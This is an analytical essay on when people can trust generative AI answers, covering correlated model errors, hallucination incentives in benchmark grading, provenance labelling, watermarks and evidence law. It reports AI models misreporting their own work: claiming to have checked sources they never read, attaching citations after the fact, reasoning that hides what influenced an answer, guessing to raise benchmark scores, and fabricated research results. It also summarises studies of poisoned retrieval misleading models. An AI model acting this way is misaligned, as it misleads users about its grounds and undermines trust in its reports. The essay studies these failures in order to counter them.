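Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that even a reliable instrument may not be good enough. We would not trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but comes close to failing on every jump. Trust requires safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have been different. Knowledge requires safety too. Someone can know that their lottery ticket has lost by reading the result in a respected newspaper, but not by inferring it from the long odds, even though that inference is almost certain to be right. Pritchard holds that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, because training makes its answers usually true without making it care about truth, so it can easily produce a false one. On this view,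 we cannot gain knowledge by trusting it.

The lottery example explains well what was wrong with the machine that printed "The bridge is open" every morning, but the argument is too general as a verdict on all generative AI. A current model will name Canberra as the capital of Australia however often and in whatever words people ask, and it is hard to see how that answer could easily have been false. Newspapers are uneven too, since they take more care over lottery results than over some quotations. AI answers are better described as safe on some questions and unsafe on others, and users often cannot tell which is which. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge from AI if they combine it with independent support.

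### Can a source pass on knowledge it lacks?

A different objection would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Baggio states the principle behind it in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*: if a hearer knows something solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker knows it too. Closure principles describe how knowledge extends from premises to conclusions, while counter-closure principles like this one trace it back to its source. The idea is that speakers can't pass on knowledge they don't have. If models have no beliefs, they have no knowledge, so by this principle nobody can gain knowledge just by believing them.

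Lackey's creationist teacher is the standard counterexample, and Baggio adds two more. Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies climate change, reads the right sources and teaches her pupils about it accurately. HealthBot-X, an imaginary medical AI with no beliefs, suggests a diagnosis of a rare disease that several doctors had missed. Baggio argues that in each case people learn something from a source that does not know it.

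Baggio then considers three replies on behalf of the principle:

- **The real source is elsewhere.** Perhaps the pupils learn from the authors of Lilith's sources. Baggio answers that a climate change denier could have written those too, and that we would happily credit Lilith if she believed what she taught.
- **The hearers do not gain knowledge.** Baggio answers that they would gain it from a believing teacher who used the same reliable material, so they gain it here.
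- **The machine is not testifying.** Baggio answers that we can judge a machine by how well it performs its function, much as we judge a heart by how well it pumps blood, without supposing that it intends anything.

The answer to the second reply is the weakest, because a defender of the principle thinks the teacher's belief is what makes the difference. The medical example is also less convincing than the classroom ones. HealthBot-X recommended an antibody test to confirm its suggestion, and it seems more natural to say the doctors knew the diagnosis once they had the result.

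Still, the objection has little force against ordinary uses of AI. The principle covers only beliefs that rest *solely* on testimony. Baggio notes that a reductionist's belief falls outside it, because that belief also rests on evidence about the source. A weaker principle requires only that somebody at the start of the chain knew, as people did with the capital of Australia. This version would rule out knowledge only when an AI system has discovered something new and a reader has only its testimony to go on. People who accepted Claude's account of the elliptic curve seeds had more than its testimony, since anyone could check the account.

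### Asking a second model

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot the same question. The more often the two make the same mistakes, the less their agreement supports the answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two models that give the same correct answer count as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

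An invented example shows the effect of such overlap. Two models each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, they agree on about 813 questions, and about 3 of those shared answers are wrong. If instead each model is wrong half the time when the other is, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on 880 questions, and 30 of those shared answers are wrong. The second opinion still helps, because the error rate is 10% for one model alone and 3.4% for answers on which both agree, but that 3.4% is about eight times the 0.4% expected with independent errors.

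Adding more models may not make the answers more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

Asking the same model again is a weaker check than asking a different one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which graduate students put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller relatives 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the result is a reason not to treat consistency as accuracy. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found error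 correlations of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Asking another company's model is therefore better, but not by much.

Agreement among models is much stronger evidence when there are many different ways to be wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that academic references given by only one model matched a real publication about 16% of the time, while 95.6% of those given by three or more models were real. Models that invent a title rarely invent the same one, but on a multiple-choice question they may all choose the same wrong option. Agreement is also informative for computer programs. In *LLMs as a Jury*, programs passed further tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs behaved identically, and 52.9% when they did not.

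Some questions have no clear right answer to check a model's answer against. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties pupils were having in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.77 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of shared bias, and it may well be. But the two human raters agreed with each other only at about 0.59 before discussing their differences, so the models matched the consensus roughly as well as one human matched the other.

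### When the models read the same pages

Chatbots with quite different training may also share errors because they retrieve the same web pages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested models from three companies on questions for which all the retrieved text had been corrupted with false information. The models agreed with one another 96% of the time and were wrong 99% of the time. The paper suggests that it is sounder to have a model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. This would help if an attacker had planted a few false pages among many accurate ones, but not if every page were false.

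Pages that contain only true statements can also mislead AI systems. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read a shared feed of true information that encouraged them to infer a rumour. They accepted the rumour more than half the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when another model reviewed the case with access to the original material. According to the paper, the problem may become harder to detect as agents summarise one another's reports, because a reader then sees several agreeing reports but not the single source behind them.

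Something similar could happen on the open web. AI already writes some published news articles. If a chatbot makes a mistake, a website publishes it, and a second chatbot finds the page, the second chatbot will seem to confirm the first. A user can guard against this only by tracing the claim to someone who had their own evidence, such as a reporter who witnessed the event.

### A capital city, a vote and a drug dose

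Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, the result of yesterday's vote in parliament, and the right dose of a medicine for their child.

| | Capital city | Yesterday's vote | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Believe it, given the record on such facts | Believe it if the chatbot searched and has a good record on recent news | Do not believe it without a record on doses |
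| Anti-reductionism | Believe it, since there is no serious reason for doubt | Believe it after seeing a reliable report | Known errors on health are a defeater until an independent source confirms the dose |
| Instrument view | Believe it, as one would a good clock | Believe it only if the search works for this kind of news | Do not believe it unless tests show reliability on doses |
| Lackey's dualism | Believe it, since the answer is reliable and the user has some reason to think so | Believe it if the search found reliable pages | Do not believe it, because the user cannot tell good answers from bad |
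| Assurance view | The chatbot's word adds nothing unless someone vouches for it | The news organisation's word counts, if the chatbot repeats it correctly | A pharmacist's word counts |

The accounts disagree least about the capital. Even Sparrow and Flenady accept that users can take responsibility for believing a machine after watching how well it performs.

The user's reason to believe the chatbot about the vote depends on whether it searched. DuVall gives the example of GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, so it could answer questions about later events only by looking them up. A good record on historical votes is no evidence that a chatbot is right about a vote held after its training data ended. If the chatbot searched, the user can open the link and is then relying on the reporter's word.

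The dose calls for the most caution, partly because a mistake could hurt the child. The right amount may also depend on age, weight and the strength of the product, so a record on simpler questions about medicines may not carry over. Even the 1% limit from 300 perfect answers would not be very reassuring. A nurse who looked up 20 doses in a shift from a source that was wrong 1% of the time would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong dose. The parent can use the chatbot to find out what to ask, but should get the dose from the leaflet in the box or from a pharmacist.

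## What must an honest AI system say about its grounds?

A parent who asks a chatbot for a drug dose could judge the answer better if the chatbot said where the figure came from. A figure that it has just read in the manufacturer's leaflet deserves more belief than one it recalled from training, even if the two figures are the same. Whether it is dishonest to leave this out depends on what honesty means, and people use the word for at least four things:

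- **Truthfulness:** saying what is true.
- **Sincerity:** saying what one's own states support. For a person, this means saying what they believe.
- **Calibration:** stating the right amount of confidence, so that statements made with 80% confidence prove right about 80% of the time.
- **Candour about grounds:** saying how one came by a claim.

A speaker can be sincere but wrong, or calibrated but misleading about its grounds. Someone who sees lorries queuing for the ferry might sincerely say that the bridge is closed when it is open. If the bridge is open on 98% of days, a system that gives it a 98% chance of being open every day is calibrated, but a driver could easily think that the system has checked today's conditions.

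Sincerity is the hardest of the four to apply to a language model, because it requires the model to have states that its words can express. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that we can credit chatbots with knowledge, since their answers are often right and would have been different if the facts had been. But Broersen argues that chatbots do not base what they say on this knowledge, and that more training will not connect the two. If that is right, a chatbot can be truthful but is neither sincere nor insincere. Candour about grounds is easier to assess, because we can check the record to see whether a system ran a search.

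### "I confirmed this"

Suppose a driver asks whether the bridge is open, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, I confirmed this on the highway authority's website." The bridge is open, but the chatbot never checked the website. The driver now has the right answer but falsely believes that the chatbot confirmed it, which is a reason not to check further.

Suppose also that the chatbot's answers about bridges are right 80% of the time when it recalls them and 98% of the time when it searches. If it recalls an answer but writes "confirmed", a driver who believes it checked will put the risk of error at 2% when it is really 20%. If the chatbot searches half the time but always writes "confirmed", its "confirmed" answers are right 89% of the time, and readers can't use the word to tell which answers are more reliable.

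An invented check can also look like corroboration. The driver may think the website confirmed what the chatbot remembered, and so count two sources when there was only one.

A chatbot can imply that it has consulted a source when it hasn't, even if everything it states is true. "According to the highway authority, the bridge is open" may be accurate, but it suggests that the chatbot has consulted the authority. A link at the end of a sentence suggests the same about the linked page. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) calls a citation marker "a promise about provenance".

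### Why guessing pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarises a research paper of the same name and year, defines hallucinations as confident but untrue answers from a model. The paper attributes them partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

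Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up choosing the ones that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

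Models keep guessing because of how they are graded, but the errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. A country's capital may appear thousands of times in the training text, but a person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and the model can't infer the date from a pattern. For a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, in which a large number of facts seen only once suggests that many others are probably missing from the sample.

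This limit applies to models that have only learned to predict text. With further training they can learn to say "I don't know", and with a search tool they can look up the birthday.

Both papers propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. The grader picks a confidence threshold, t, and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, then answering earns on average:

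q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A guess at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the zero for abstaining. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 paper.)

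| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The column with no penalty suits a pub quiz, and a question about a child's medicine needs a standard at least as strict as the last column's. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask something, so a chatbot would have to judge from the question how much an error would matter.

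### What happened when the scoring changed

Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they still guessed too much. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model's average score was below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

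The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Training a model with the penalty proved difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small model a different threshold with each question and rewarded it using the formula above. The model learned to abstain more, but by about the same amount at every threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty.

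Training the model to state its confidence was more successful. One of the reward rules gives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90% or 30%, so it maximizes its reward by reporting its confidence accurately. Software can then withhold any answer whose stated confidence falls below the user's threshold.

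The trained model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite knowing far fewer of the answers. Calibration is therefore partly separate from knowledge, and a model that knows little need not mislead. Wu and colleagues also had the model flag individual doubtful claims in its solutions to hard maths problems. This improved the ratio of right to wrong statements much less than declining whole answers did (0.183 against 0.806 on a logarithmic scale), which suggests that identifying the weak part of an answer is harder than recognising that the answer is weak.

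Ten months later, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explained why the original approach had failed. In training, the model attempts each question several times. The method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, abstaining in four and answering wrongly in the other four. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, it falls 0.5 below the average and the spread is 0.5, which gives −1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, it falls 4.5 below the average and the spread is 4.5, which also gives −1. The division removes the size of the penalty, so the model cannot learn to treat the two cases differently.

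He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their small model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This is clear progress, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have got 81% on average.

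The result also counts against the strongest version of Broersen's view. If a model abstains more on the questions it would get wrong, something in it that tracks the truth is influencing its output. But even perfect calibration shows a user only how likely an answer is to be right. Two answers can each deserve 90% confidence even though one comes from this afternoon's notice and the other from an old forum post, and a driver would want to check them in different ways.

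### Are the stated grounds the real ones?

A system that states its grounds may state the wrong ones. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes citation correctness (the source supports the claim) from citation faithfulness (the model used the source to produce the claim). Audits of citation support measure correctness. A citation would be correct but unfaithful if the model recalled an answer from training and then attached a retrieved page that happened to agree.

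Khan and Bhuyan tested for this by altering the passages a model could cite. They gave the model a question and five passages, and required one citation for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

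Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible.

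Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but they measured how often matching words could make the model switch a citation from a good source to another one. Some of the citations that didn't change may also have been added after the model had settled on its answer, so the true rate could be higher. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

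*How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that researchers must look inside a model to judge faithfulness, because the model can produce the same text from a document or from memory. This is true of a single answer, but Khan and Bhuyan learned a good deal without looking inside the model, by changing one passage and seeing what happened to the citation.

Models' explanations of their reasoning have a similar problem. Many models write out their reasoning before giving the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose parameters are public, adding hints such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

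Most users see only the final answer, which reveals less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words connected with the hint in 10,506 responses where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

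In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints in its reasoning 90% of the time, more often than any other model. But the word search of its responses found that 92.5% mentioned the hint in the reasoning and not in the final answer. A user who saw only the answer would have had almost no sign of what had influenced it.

These figures are hard to interpret because a model may choose a hinted answer that it would have chosen anyway. A word search also counts any mention of "professor", even if the model never says that the professor's opinion decided the matter. The search found the hint mentioned somewhere in nearly 98% of responses that followed a professor, but when Young had another AI model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence, the figure was 54%. Final answers are also short, and people leave things out of short answers too. It is harmless to omit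 a routine step, but not to omit that the answer came from a leaked key.

### When a statement about grounds is evidence

Šekrst gives two conditions, reference and causation, for accepting what a model outputs about its own mind. They also suit statements about grounds. If a chatbot writes "I read this on the authority's website", the words must refer to that chatbot and its answer, and having read it there must be one of the reasons the chatbot wrote the sentence.

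The word "I" in a model's output can fail to refer to the model, because people wrote most of the training text. When Šekrst asked a trained model to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day. A model may likewise write "I checked the website this morning" because the sentence is common in human writing, in which case it doesn't report a check that anyone made.

Even when "I checked" refers to the right system, a search may not be what caused the chatbot to write it. A developer could test this by asking the same questions with the search tool on and off. Suppose the chatbot writes "I checked" in 95% of answers when it has searched and in 2% when it has not. The phrase is then about 48 times as likely after a search as without one, so it is good evidence that a search took place. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the phrase is very weak evidence.

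If a standard warning that the chatbot can make mistakes appears under every answer, users learn nothing from it about any particular answer. A trained denial of consciousness has the same weakness.

Šekrst tested only small models, and only on statements about themselves, so the results don't show how often current chatbots report searches they never ran. That question is much easier to settle than whether a model is conscious, because the software that runs the searches can keep a log. It could also add the words "read at 4.10 p.m." itself, so users wouldn't have to rely on the model's account.

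### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective framing. That would rule out both the invented check and the misleading "according to". Claude should also convey no more confidence than it has, and the reasoning it writes before an answer should reflect what drives its behaviour. Young's results suggest that this last requirement is the hardest to meet, although the 12 models tested did not include Claude.

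OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says they should not mislead users through false statements or by withholding important facts, and should be open about their confidence and what they have done. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it is consistent with any penalty above zero for wrong answers, whether the penalty makes guessing worthwhile at 1% confidence or only at 99%.

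Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose a framework with three requirements. It is a research proposal and does not bind Google's products.

- **Competence.** A system should show that it can judge evidence in a field, and should reliably tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. People should agree on the level of competence a field requires before anyone deploys the system widely.
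- **Falsifiability.** On request, a system should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used and how it vetted its sources. It should also state what would make the conclusion no longer hold.
- **Epistemic virtue.** A system should avoid asserting falsehoods, be honest about the limits of its knowledge, and revise its claims when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues judge this by behaviour, whatever the system's internal states.

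The two companies' rules focus more on not misleading people than on giving them the means to check, which the framework emphasizes more. A rule against false impressions is hard to enforce from outside because someone has to work out what impression an answer gave. Anyone can test a statement such as "this conclusion fails if the page is more than a day old". But the framework requires the explanation only when someone asks for it, and a driver who has just read "I confirmed this" has no obvious reason to ask.

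A written rule also does not guarantee the behaviour, as the fabricated research results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed.

### One answer, rewritten

Suppose that at half past four a driver asks whether they can cross the bridge at nine that evening, and a chatbot answers:

> Yes, I've confirmed that the bridge is open, so you can cross at nine.

This time the chatbot did run a search. An answer that showed its grounds might read:

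> You may not be able to cross at nine. The highway authority's page listed the bridge as open at 4.10 p.m. (read). The forecast is for gusts of 55 mph from eight o'clock (read). I recall that the bridge closes when gusts reach 50 mph, but I haven't checked this (recalled). If that's right, it will probably close this evening (inferred). I suggest checking the authority's page again before you leave.

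Separating the grounds has changed the answer. The page supported a claim about ten past four, and the original version extended it to nine o'clock. The driver can also see which step is least certain. If the forecast has an 80% chance of being right and the recalled limit a 90% chance, independently of each other, there is a 72% chance that both are right. Looking up the limit would remove most of the doubt about it.

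A claim with any of these labels can still be false. A "read" label shows that the system opened a page, but the page may be wrong or the system may have misread it. Marchal and colleagues suggest a different kind of mark, which would show the quality of a source by distinguishing, for instance, a peer-reviewed consensus from a collection of blogs. The two kinds could be used together, since the quality of a source doesn't show whether the chatbot read it carefully or recalled it accurately.

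One objection is that readers will ignore the labels. People already skip the warnings under chatbots' answers, and doctors learn to click past drug alerts when most of them are irrelevant. Someone who wants a yes or no may also find the longer answer annoying and switch to a chatbot that simply says yes. Companies competing for users would then have a reason to drop the labels.

The objection is strong if every sentence must be labelled. In an answer with 20 statements, 17 may summarise a page that the reader can open, and labelling those adds little. The other three might be a figure recalled from memory, an inference and a claim from a two-year-old page. Labelling only these gives the reader three labels to notice instead of 20. It also makes sense to label more when a mistake could do serious harm, so a child's medicine dose needs a label even though the capital of Australia does not.

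Labels can be useful even if most people ignore them. If 50,000 people receive much the same answer and one in a thousand opens the page behind a "read" label, 50 people could notice if the page doesn't support the answer. A journalist who wants to quote the answer can go straight to the figure labeled "recalled" and check it. If a company's chatbot labels a page "read" without having opened it, the company has made a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than a misleading tone.

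## What should a provenance record contain, and what can it prove?

Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and what happened to it on the way. For example, proving that a chatbot labelled a page "read" without opening it requires a record of the pages it opened. The word "provenance" covers both who or what made a text or file and what evidence supports the claims in it. People often confuse these questions, but they need separate answers, because a genuine newspaper article can contain a false claim and an AI-written sentence can be supported by excellent evidence.

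Marchal and colleagues point out that current tools mainly indicate whether AI generated something, which is a poor guide to whether to believe it. People can mislead with a real photo by putting it in the wrong context, and an AI tool may only have removed a picture's background.

### Who or what made it

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching signed information to photos, videos, PDFs and other files. This information is known as a Content Credential. For a photo of a council meeting, it works roughly like this:

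1. The camera stores facts about the photo, such as the time and the camera model.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone altered the image.
3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether it trusts whoever issued the certificate.

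If an editor crops the photo, the editing program adds a new signed entry and keeps the old one. An AI image generator can also attach to its pictures a signed entry recording that it generated them. But a screenshot has no credential, and many websites strip credentials from uploaded files. A missing credential proves very little, since most genuine photos never had one.

Text is harder to keep attached to a provenance record, because anyone can copy the words without the file. A watermark avoids this problem by putting the mark in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. Before the model picks each word, software uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the green words somewhat more likely. A detector that has the key repeats the sorting and counts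 the green words. Google's SynthID uses a related method.

Suppose a 200-word passage contains 140 green words. Without a watermark, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1, and the chance of getting 140 or more would be less than one in 100 million. If someone rewrites the second half, the count might fall to 120, which unwatermarked text would reach about 0.3% of the time. In a single 20-word sentence, unwatermarked text would reach 14 green words about 6% of the time, so a watermark is little use for one sentence about a council vote.

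| What happens to an AI-written article | Signed credential on a PDF of it | Watermark in its wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forwards the file | Survives | Survives |
| Someone changes one figure in the file | The check fails, which reveals the change | Survives, and nobody notices the change |
| Someone pastes the text into an email | Lost | Survives |
| Someone translates or thoroughly rewrites it | Lost | Mostly or wholly lost |

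A watermark that survives editing can therefore mislead people. If someone changes a vote of 6–5 to 7–4 in a watermarked article, a detector will still attribute the article to the AI model, even though a person introduced the error.

### What the claim rests on

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2023) proposed a standard for this question called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A person applying it first rewrites a sentence so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "It passed 7–4 last night" might become "Northfield council voted 7–4 on 10 November 2026 to close the Mill Road library." If they can't tell what the sentence means, they stop there. Otherwise, they put "according to this source" in front of the rewritten sentence and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with it. An article that reports the closure but not the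 count does not pass. The date matters because a source may support a claim about one time but not another, as the highway authority's page did for the bridge.

AIS covers only the link between a sentence and its source, and the source may itself have copied something wrong. To describe a whole chain, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a model called PROV in 2013. It has three basic parts:

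- **Entities** are the things that have a history, such as a reporter's notes, an article or a chatbot's sentence.
- **Activities** happen over time and use or produce entities. Writing, editing and searching are activities.
- **Agents** are people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

Labelled links join these parts. One article "was derived from" another, a search "used" a page, and a chatbot "acted on behalf of" a company. The last kind of link connects the software to someone who can bear responsibility, since many philosophers would object to giving any to the software itself.

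### A record for one sentence

Suppose a chatbot tells a user on Wednesday morning, "Northfield council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library," and cites two local papers, the Gazette and the Herald. A full provenance record for the invented case might look like this.

| Item | How and when it was made | Source and changes | Who checked it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
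| Notes | Ann Lee, a news agency reporter, watched the vote on Tuesday 10 November at 8.52 p.m. | The vote itself | Nobody | Lee |
| Wire report | Lee wrote it at 9.40 p.m. | Her notes | An agency editor, against the notes | The agency |
| Gazette article | The night desk published it on Wednesday at 6 a.m. | The wire report, shortened | Nobody | The Gazette |
| Herald article | The web desk published it on Wednesday at 7.15 a.m. | The wire report, with a new headline and no agency credit | A sub-editor, for spelling | The Herald |
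| Chatbot's sentence | Version 3.1 of the model retrieved both articles at 10.02 a.m. and wrote it at 10.03 | Both articles, combined into one sentence | Software, which found that both articles support it | The company that runs the chatbot |

Both articles rest on Lee's count, so the second adds nothing to the first. A user who saw only the two links would probably think there were two sources. The user could not easily have discovered the shared source by reading the articles, because the Herald had removed the agency's name.

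The record depends on the Herald sharing what it knows. If it does not, software can check the articles for sentences that also appear in earlier wire reports. Matches would be good evidence of copying, but the record should mark the link as inferred.

On Friday the council publishes its minutes, which give the vote as 6–5. Two pages now give 7–4 and only one gives 6–5, but the record traces both articles back to one reporter's count. The choice is therefore between that count and the clerk's official one, and the clerk is more likely to be right. The software correctly found that both articles supported the sentence, so the sentence passed the AIS test even though it was false.

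The links can also be followed forward, so once the agency corrects its report, the Gazette, the Herald and the chatbot company can find everything they derived from it. Marchal and colleagues suggest that developers could publicly log retractions of false outputs, and a record like this would show which outputs to retract.

For a retrieved page, software can log the address, the time and a hash of the text, and keep a copy in case the page changes. When a model recalls something from training, there is no page to log. Researchers have methods for estimating which training texts influenced an answer, but Marchal and colleagues caution that these may not work on the largest models. The record can include the model's version and the date its training data ended, and should otherwise list the source as unknown.

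Marchal and colleagues also propose that an AI agent answering another agent's question should summarize the sources it used and how it weighted them. Such a summary would be convenient, but a log kept by separate software is better evidence, because models' accounts of their own reasoning often leave out what influenced them.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about who or what made the content. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. Organisations must do the same for AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

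The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The voluntary code, published in June, offers practical steps for meeting them. Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. On 3 August, Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that Article 50 was in effect. However, BriefTea's short news item *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December as the start date for the duty to mark output. A grace period for systems already on the market would explain the difference, but the item doesn't mention one.

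An AI-written article with the wrong vote count would comply with Article 50 if its publisher labelled it as AI-generated, even if it named no source. The exception for edited text comes closer to what readers need, because a publisher can use it only if someone takes editorial responsibility. But readers of an article published under that exception may never learn that AI wrote it.

### Hearsay and machines

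Courts ask more about what a claim rests on. Suppose a witness testifies, "My neighbour told me the defendant's car was outside the bank." If a lawyer offers this to prove where the car was, it is hearsay. The neighbour is not under oath, and nobody can ask how far away they were standing or whether they dislike the defendant. American courts therefore exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, as one does for many routine business records.

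The federal hearsay rule covers only statements by a person. In a summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would partly fill this gap. The first draft applied the reliability standards for expert witnesses to "machine-generated" evidence that a party presents without an expert. Most commenters thought that term was too broad, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some thought a rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

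In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, and would have to notify the other side.

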